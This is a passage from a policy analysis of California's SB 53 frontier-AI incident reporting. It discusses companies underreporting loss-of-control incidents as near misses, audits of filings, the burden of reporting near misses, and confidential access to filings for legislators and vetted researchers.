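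If politicians praise companies for low incident counts, engineers may game the counts by labeling a loss of control as a near miss or recording its discovery a few weeks late. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars had a similar weakness. The state should therefore not set targets for the number of incidents, and it should have auditors compare a sample of filings with the original logs. IAPS adds that penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting would give companies a strong reason to set up proper procedures. Publishing near misses next to incidents would make some relabeling visible, because one count would fall as the other rose.

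The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 partly because it would make developers spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The extra fields would add little work, since a company that has investigated an incident should already know when it happened and how it was discovered. Reporting near misses would add much more. If there were 80 losses of control a year and ten near misses for each, Cal OES would receive 800 extra filings. Companies could report routine near misses in quarterly batches, as long as Cal OES published the number of events and not just the number of batches, but urgent ones would still need their own reports.

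More detail might make an incomplete count look more reliable than it is. Cal OES could reduce this risk by stating on the one-page summary that the total is a minimum, along with how many developers it covers and how many filings await review. The summary should also give the reporting rate if an audit has measured it. Some readers will still quote only the total, so the warning should be in the same sentence as the number. Withholding the number would not remove the risk, because people could also read official silence as good news.

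### Confidential access instead of fuller publication

Officials could still show a small group the details they decide are too sensitive to publish. Cal OES is already allowed to send incident reports to the Legislature, but it is not required to. Legislators could give designated members and staff a right to read the filings, including the summaries of internal risk, in a secure room. Vetted researchers could also work there and publish their results after officials check them for identifying details.

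These readers could match employee warnings to company reports, remove duplicates and check whether the same weakness keeps appearing, which the public can't do with totals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) likewise emphasizes getting usable information quickly to "the right sets of actors". The Forum is an industry body, and its members have an interest in who those actors are.

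Independence would be hard to secure because experts move between government, research and the companies. Since the Carnegie study, one of its authors has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. None of this suggests misconduct, but a researcher who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticize it. California's new law on AI auditors bars a firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. A similar rule for researchers could also cover the 12 months after they saw the files.

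Confidential access would work better as a supplement to the ten fields than as a replacement. Everyone would see basic counts, and the few people who need to check them would see individual filings. With confidential access alone, voters and most legislators would have to trust a few people who could not fully explain their conclusions, and an engineer at another company would learn nothing from the files. Legislators could also ask the people with access to state publicly each year whether the published report fairly represents the filings.
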